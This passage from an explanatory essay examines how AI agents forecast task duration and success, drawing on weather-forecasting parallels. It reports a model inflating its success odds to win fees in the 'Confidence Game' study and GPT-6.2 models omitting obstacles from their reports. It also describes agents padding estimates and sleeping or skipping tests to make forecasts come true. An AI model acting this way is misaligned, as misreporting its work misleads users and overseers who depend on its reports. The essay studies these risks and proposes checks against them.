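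When Lin and colleagues trained models on either Sokoban or Search-R1 and tested them on the other, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. A forecaster trained on puzzles is therefore unlikely to be much use for login bugs.

### Warnings that come late

On runs that failed, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish, even after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much less optimistic only in the last fifth of the run. A developer relying on these forecasts would usually get a warning when little of the budget was left to save.

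Even so, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved many tokens:

| | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms, as a share of forecasts on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

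The rule would have lowered the models' success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Savings this large are surprising if most warnings come in the last fifth of a run. One likely reason is that a single early alarm stops a run, even if the model's forecast would have changed a turn later. The savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench, and close to zero on the short Search-R1 runs. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues made half the cases impossible by setting random targets and limits, some far out of reach. These impossible cases may be easier to recognise than a bug fix that is slowly going wrong.

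A run that would have fixed the bug with more tokens still counted as an "impossible" failure, so the right response to some alarms would be to raise the token limit.

For these reasons, it seems better for the agent to ask the user when an alarm goes off than to stop automatically. Suppose the agent succeeds on 70 of every 100 runs, and its alarms catch half of the 30 failures but also go off on three runs that would have succeeded. An alarm is then right 15 times out of 18. Stopping automatically would lose three good fixes, and the user might save some of them by looking at the work first. Alarms would be less informative with the agents Kaddour and colleagues tested, because those agents' confidence fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones.

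### Why tokens run low and minutes run high

Lin et al. and Bai et al. found that agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use, while AgentTime found that agents overestimate how many minutes they will take. No experiment has explained the difference. Agents may underestimate tokens because their plans leave out failed tests and repairs, and overestimate minutes because they assume they work at closer to a human pace.

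Models may also underestimate token use partly because they forecast the most likely amount. In the worked example, the most likely run time is 10.5 minutes, but 79% of runs take longer. If token use is similarly skewed, a range centred on the most likely amount will usually be too low, even if the model estimates that amount correctly.

If the explanation about pace is right, an agent's first forecast could be too long and its later ones too short. Once the harness shows the agent how long each step is taking, the agent no longer has to guess its speed, but it may still leave out time for later repairs. Dividing every forecast by three would then make the later ones worse, so the harness should check first forecasts and updates against its log separately.

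### Do revisions cost trust?

Weather forecasters sometimes avoid changing a forecast because they fear the public will trust them less. In October 2016, forecasters predicted extreme winds in western Washington State for a Saturday. By late Friday the danger had clearly fallen, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved farther out to sea, and critics across the country attacked the forecast as exaggerated.

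Burgeno (2022), working with Joslyn of the road-salting studies, tested this fear in four experiments in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates*. Participants were supposed to advise schools to close on a Wednesday if they expected at least six inches of snow. They saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision, learned how much snow fell and rated their trust in the forecasts.

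In the first experiment, 368 students did this 24 times. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving it open in deep snow, and they earned cash for the points they kept. Some forecast providers always repeated Monday's figure on Tuesday, while others always changed it. In the main trials, half of the Tuesday forecasts were exactly right and half were off by two inches.

Changing the forecast reduced trust in the first three experiments combined, but in most cases an inaccurate forecast reduced it more. Changed forecasts also made people expect a wider range of outcomes and decide to close schools more often. So the change gave them some sense of the uncertainty, even when the forecast was a single number.

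In the fourth experiment, which used forecasts based on real storms, changed forecasts increased trust. Half of the participants also saw the chance of at least six inches of snow, which helped them make better decisions. In the first experiment, adding a probability made no difference to trust, perhaps because the probabilities were unreliable. Deep snow fell half the time at every forecast probability from 30% to 60%.

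These results favour revising an agent's forecast when the evidence changes. If the agent sticks to "20 minutes" to look consistent, it will be wrong on every run that takes longer, and the developer will notice. But the snow forecasts changed only once, and in the first three experiments they rose as often as they fell. An agent might revise its forecast many times, and on a long run with no other news, the predicted finish keeps moving later, from minute 20 to minute 34, then 57, then 79. Even if each forecast is calibrated, the developer may see the repeated delays as broken promises.

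Burgeno cites research suggesting that people expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. A developer who sees a forecast rise from 20 minutes to 34 may therefore expect it to rise again. The agent can avoid some further increases by making all known changes at once. If it discovers that it must run the six-minute test suite three more times, it should add all 18 minutes immediately.

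### What an update should contain

An update should give the new forecast in full and make clear that it replaces the old one. In research on financial advice, which Burgeno also cites, people given two conflicting figures tended to average them. Averaging makes sense for two advisers' figures, but not for an agent's old and new forecasts, because the new one already reflects what the agent knew before. The agent should also give the expected finishing time, because a developer who opens the message ten minutes late could easily misread "another 14 minutes".

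When an agent revises its forecast, it should explain what changed. If it says "The fix works, but it broke two other tests," the developer can judge whether the delay is reasonable, and she may know why those tests broke. "This is taking longer than expected" tells her only that time has passed, which she can already see.

The agent can update a displayed forecast quietly and notify the user only when the change could affect what they do. In the snow task, the schools stay open if the forecast goes from three inches to five, but should close if it goes from four to six. A change from 20 minutes to 34 matters little to a developer who is at lunch for an hour, but it matters if she has a call in half an hour. A progress bar based on the agent's to-do list is a poor substitute for a forecast because it can fall when nothing has gone wrong.

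If success has become unlikely, the update should ask for a decision. For the login bug, which would take her 45 minutes, delegating saves the developer time when the chance of success is above a third, assuming a 15-minute check that catches every failure. The same threshold applies during the run if she can do other work while she waits, because the minutes already spent are gone whatever she decides. In the example where failed runs take longer, elapsed time alone would bring the chance below a third only after about an hour and a half. A specific obstacle could do so much sooner, such as a password the agent needs and doesn't have. After 40 minutes, the agent might write:

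"I expected to finish 20 minutes ago, but my fix broke two other tests and I don't know why yet. I'll probably need about 20 more minutes, and the chance that the fix will work is now about 50%, down from 70%. Should I continue, or would you like to take over?"

This depends on the agent mentioning the broken tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the main findings of OpenAI's safety report. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

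The finding is about how the models report their work rather than how they forecast it, but the same omission would make an updated forecast misleading. A developer who doesn't hear about a missing file can't supply it, and she has no reason to doubt a forecast that ignores it. OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests that a harness should explicitly instruct the agent to report what has blocked the work. The harness can also check the agent's answer against its own record of every command that failed.

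## What could lead an agent to misstate its forecasts?

Suppose an agent tells the developer that a fix has an 85% chance of working when the true chance is 15%. The agent may have honestly misjudged the task, or it may have distorted its forecast, expecting 15% but reporting 85% because the higher figure made her more likely to delegate. She can't tell which happened from the number alone, but giving the agent better information corrects only honest misjudgment.

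Most of the errors that researchers have measured seem to be honest mistakes. Agents usually overestimate their run times, which puts users off, whereas an agent trying to win work would give short estimates. Agents also overestimate their odds of success, which could help them win work, but in the bug-fixing experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models were overconfident even though they had nothing to gain by it.

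A researcher must know what an agent believes in order to detect a distortion in its forecast. One way to ensure this is to tell the agent its true odds of success, so that it doesn't have to estimate them.

### The Confidence Game

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used this method in *The Confidence Game*, published in October 2026. They began with a mathematical model of a user and an agent interacting over two rounds. In each round, the user has a task worth $1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but costs her 50 cents of effort, or pay the agent 10 cents and risk a failure. Doing it herself leaves her 50 cents better off. On average, delegating leaves her better off by $1 times the chance of success, minus the 10 cents, so it is the better choice when that chance is above 60%.

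| | What the agent knows | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the task is easy (85% chance of success) or hard (15%) | Yes | Only what the agent reports |
| Whether the agent is honest or strategic | Yes | A starting belief, which she revises |
| Whether 80% or only 20% of the agent's tasks are easy for it | Yes | A starting belief, which she revises |
| Whether the work succeeded | Yes, if it did the task | Only if she delegated |

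The agent reports either an 85% or a 15% chance of success. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic agent reports whichever will earn it the most in fees, and it keeps the fee even when it fails.

The user sees an outcome only when she delegates the task. If the developer fixes the login bug herself, nobody learns whether the agent could have done it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its reputation by reporting a 15% chance of success so that she turns it down.

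### Why honest reporting breaks down

If every agent reported truthfully and the user knew it, she would delegate whenever an agent reported 85%. Some of those tasks would fail, but she would blame bad luck, since only agents with easy tasks would claim 85%. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim 85%, collect the fee and probably fail, without making her doubt its honesty. Lying would earn it 10 cents without penalty. Truthful reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

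Lying becomes risky for an agent once the user expects some agents to lie. Suppose she thinks that half of agents are honest, that half of tasks are easy, and that strategic agents always claim 85%. When an agent reports 85%, she then puts the chance of success at about 62%, so she still delegates. If the task fails, her belief that the agent is honest drops from 50% to 13%, and she won't delegate in the second round.

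A strategic agent that lies about a hard task gains 10 cents now but has an 85% chance of losing the next fee. Lying is worthwhile if the current fee matters to it more than 85% as much as the next one. A more patient agent lies about only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and lying would again carry no risk to the next fee. An agent whose reputation is good enough to survive a failure always lies about hard tasks.

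Strategic agents may also understate their odds in some equilibria, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

### A model that knew its odds

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, and told it each task's true chance of success. They collected 3,999 reports across 100 situations, which differed in what the user believed and how much the current fee mattered. The model reported an 85% chance in 56% of cases where the true chance was 15%, but understated the chance in only about 2% of cases where it was 85%.

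Misjudgement can't explain these reports, but the reports don't show how the model ordinarily behaves either. Under the prompt, the agent earned a payoff for being chosen, whether or not it succeeded, and was told to maximize its total payoff. The prompt also labelled the agent "STRATEGIC" and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows a response to incentives. The results also varied with the prompt's wording. The model claimed 85% on 56% of hard tasks in the main results, and on between 62% and 86% with four other prompts.

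In situations where always claiming 85% had the highest payoff, the model did so on 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have held back partly because it underestimated how well lying would work, and probably not out of honesty. The model wrote down the payoff it expected from each report, and these figures correspond to the user accepting a claim of 85% only about 68% of the time, even in situations where she always would. When it expected a higher payoff from one report than the other, it chose that report 95% of the time.

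A second experiment was closer to ordinary use, because the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice maths questions. Outside the game, it stated 82% confidence on average and got 73% right. Inside the game, its overconfidence rose from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became less informative. It was 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 14 points higher inside it. The game prompt again told the model it was strategic, so the fee may not have caused the whole change.

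Real agents don't collect fees, but training could have a similar effect if it rewards answers users like, or if a company keeps whichever version people use most. This could happen without anyone intending it. The experiments don't show whether it has happened to any agent on the market.

### What the inflation costs

If half of an agent's tasks are hard and it inflates its forecasts as often as gpt-oss-120b did, the true chance of success when it reports 85% averages about 60%, the level at which delegating stops being worthwhile. A user who knows this can discount the report, but she can't tell which of the "85%" tasks are hard.

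The researchers used the model's measured reports to calculate how an ideal user would act over two rounds. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have saved her compared with doing everything herself. Knowing exactly how often the agent inflated its reports would recover only about 20 of those 68 percentage points.

These are calculations for one set of payoffs, with no human participants. The estimated loss rises to 85% with the prompt that produced the most damaging reports.

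### Overstated chances of rain

Commercial weather forecasts are a human parallel. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 US places between 2004 and 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

The company may have had a motive to overstate the chance of rain. *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, which argues that people don't mind an unexpectedly dry day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias towards rain, "we'd probably be in trouble". *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) includes a longer passage, which adds that catering to viewers can mean deliberately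 risking less accurate forecasts.

Bickel and Kim suggest a less deliberate cause, after working closely with Rose to understand how the company made its forecasts. The forecasters didn't edit the percentages directly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the numbers to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. This awkward software could therefore have produced the same bias as a wish to please viewers, and the forecast record alone isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

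The Weather Channel had a clearer motive for avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain. It believed that viewers would take them as a lack of knowledge, according to *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011). In the earlier data, its forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. But rain falls on roughly one day in five, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was much more likely than usual.

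The 2011 study also covered the National Weather Service, a public agency. The table shows the average chance of rain forecast for the next day minus how often it rained, in percentage points.

| | April–September | October–March |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–2006 | +6.4 | +1.4 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–2010 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| National Weather Service, 2008–2010 | −3.0 | −1.7 |

The agency's public forecasts understated rain, partly because it usually left chances of 10% or less blank and Bickel and colleagues counted the blanks as zero. They were also more skilful than The Weather Channel's. In the colder months, the agency's next-day forecasts had a Brier score (a measure of error) 47% lower than that of a forecaster who always stated the average rate of rain, compared with 42% lower for The Weather Channel. By then, The Weather Channel had largely stopped overstating rain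 on average, and over all its forecasts up to nine days ahead it slightly understated it. The second study left out same-day forecasts, so it doesn't show whether it still rained only 5.5% of the time when the company forecast a 20% chance for the same day.

This comparison is only weak evidence that commercial motives bias forecasts, because public forecasters can also be biased and commercial ones can improve their forecasts without losing their audience.

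### Estimates that come true by waiting

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can influence whether its own forecast comes true. If it says a login bug will take an hour to fix and finishes in 20 minutes, it can wait another 40 before reporting that it's done. It can also meet an estimate that was too short by skipping tests or handing over unfinished work.

An agent can pad its estimate and then wait until the announced time to deliver its work, which hides the padding from a score that would otherwise expose it. Suppose a company scores its agents with the pinball loss for the 75% quantile. For the login bug, an agent that honestly announces 34 minutes has an average loss of about 8. An agent that announces two hours and always waits until then to deliver the fix has an average loss of about 0.4. Yet its estimates are useless, and its users wait two hours for a 20-minute fix.

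Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can control their run time this closely. They gave each agent each of the 222 AgentTime tasks three times and told it to work for the full length of a set period. The periods ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and the longest period for a task was usually 16 times the shortest.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
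| Typical error, in either direction | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in run time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Astra is much better at finishing in a given time than at predicting how long it needs. An agent like this could make its estimates look accurate by pacing its work to match them, without forecasting any better.

Astra didn't always use the time to improve its work. Of 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, there were 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then slept, meaning it ran a command that does nothing until a set time has passed. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may have been useful. Its score was higher with the longest time request than with the shortest on only 23% of tasks.

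None of this shows intent to deceive. The user had asked the agent to work for the full period, so it may have slept to comply once it had nothing left to do. Nobody scored a forecast in these runs, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that sleeping is not evidence of evading a monitor. The experiment shows that Astra can often end a run at a chosen time, but not that it would wait to make an estimate look accurate.

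The earlier ProgramBench test provides a little evidence that agents don't delay finishing to make their forecasts come true. GPT-5.5 had access to its own forecasts while it worked, and it usually finished long before the time it had stated. But it was an older model and wasn't rewarded for accuracy.

### Possible remedies

A separate system could make the forecast. If the harness calculates it from past runs and never shows it to the agent, the agent can't inflate the number or aim for it. A separate system can still make honest errors, as the overconfident reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues did. And if the same company sells the agent and writes the harness, it still has a commercial interest in the forecast.

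Published track records would let outsiders check whether an agent inflates its forecasts. The Weather Channel didn't archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to save them from its website every day. For agents, the harness could save each forecast before the run starts, where neither the agent nor the company can change it later. Outsiders could then detect large inflation quickly. If an agent claims an 85% chance of success on each of 20 tasks and the true chance is 60%, it will succeed at about 12. An agent whose claims of 85% were correct would succeed at 12 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

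An agent's record has no outcomes for tasks the user didn't delegate. If an agent gives itself a 15% chance of success and the user does the task herself, no outcome can show that the figure was too low. She could fill this gap by occasionally delegating a randomly chosen task she would otherwise have kept, though each trial costs money. Auditors would also have to decide how to treat missing forecasts, as they did with the weather agency's blanks, since an agent could improve its results by not giving forecasts for difficult tasks.

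Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only under certain conditions. *The Confidence Game* cites research showing that some of their guarantees fail when the forecast influences a decision that affects the outcome, or when the forecaster has a stake in that decision. Its own payoffs give an example. Suppose the agent pays a penalty of k cents times the squared error whenever it does a task, and consider a single round:

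- On a hard task, claiming 85% gives an average squared error of 0.62. The penalty outweighs the 10-cent fee only if k is above about 16.
- On an easy task, truthfully claiming 85% still gives an average squared error of 0.13. If k is above about 78, the agent loses money by doing the task, so it will claim 15% to avoid being chosen.

The penalty therefore has to be large enough to stop the agent from inflating its odds, but not so large that the agent hides its ability to do some tasks. Whoever sets the penalty needs to know how much the agent gains from being chosen, which is harder to measure in a trained model than in a game with a stated fee.

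The harness could score time estimates against when the result last changed instead of when the session ended, so that the agent would gain nothing by sleeping. An agent could still save a trivial edit for the end, so a safer check is to run some of the same tasks in sessions without access to the forecast and compare the run times.

Anthropic and OpenAI also ask their models, in published documents, to be honest. Such a rule forbids an agent from claiming 85% when it believes 15%, but it can't correct an honest error. Publishing the rule also doesn't prove that a model follows it when training or a prompt rewards something else. The Pennsylvania experiment doesn't show whether a model would, because its prompt allowed the model to misreport. A better test would keep the fee and the true odds, drop the word "strategic", add the developer's honesty rule and count how often the model still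 claims 85%.
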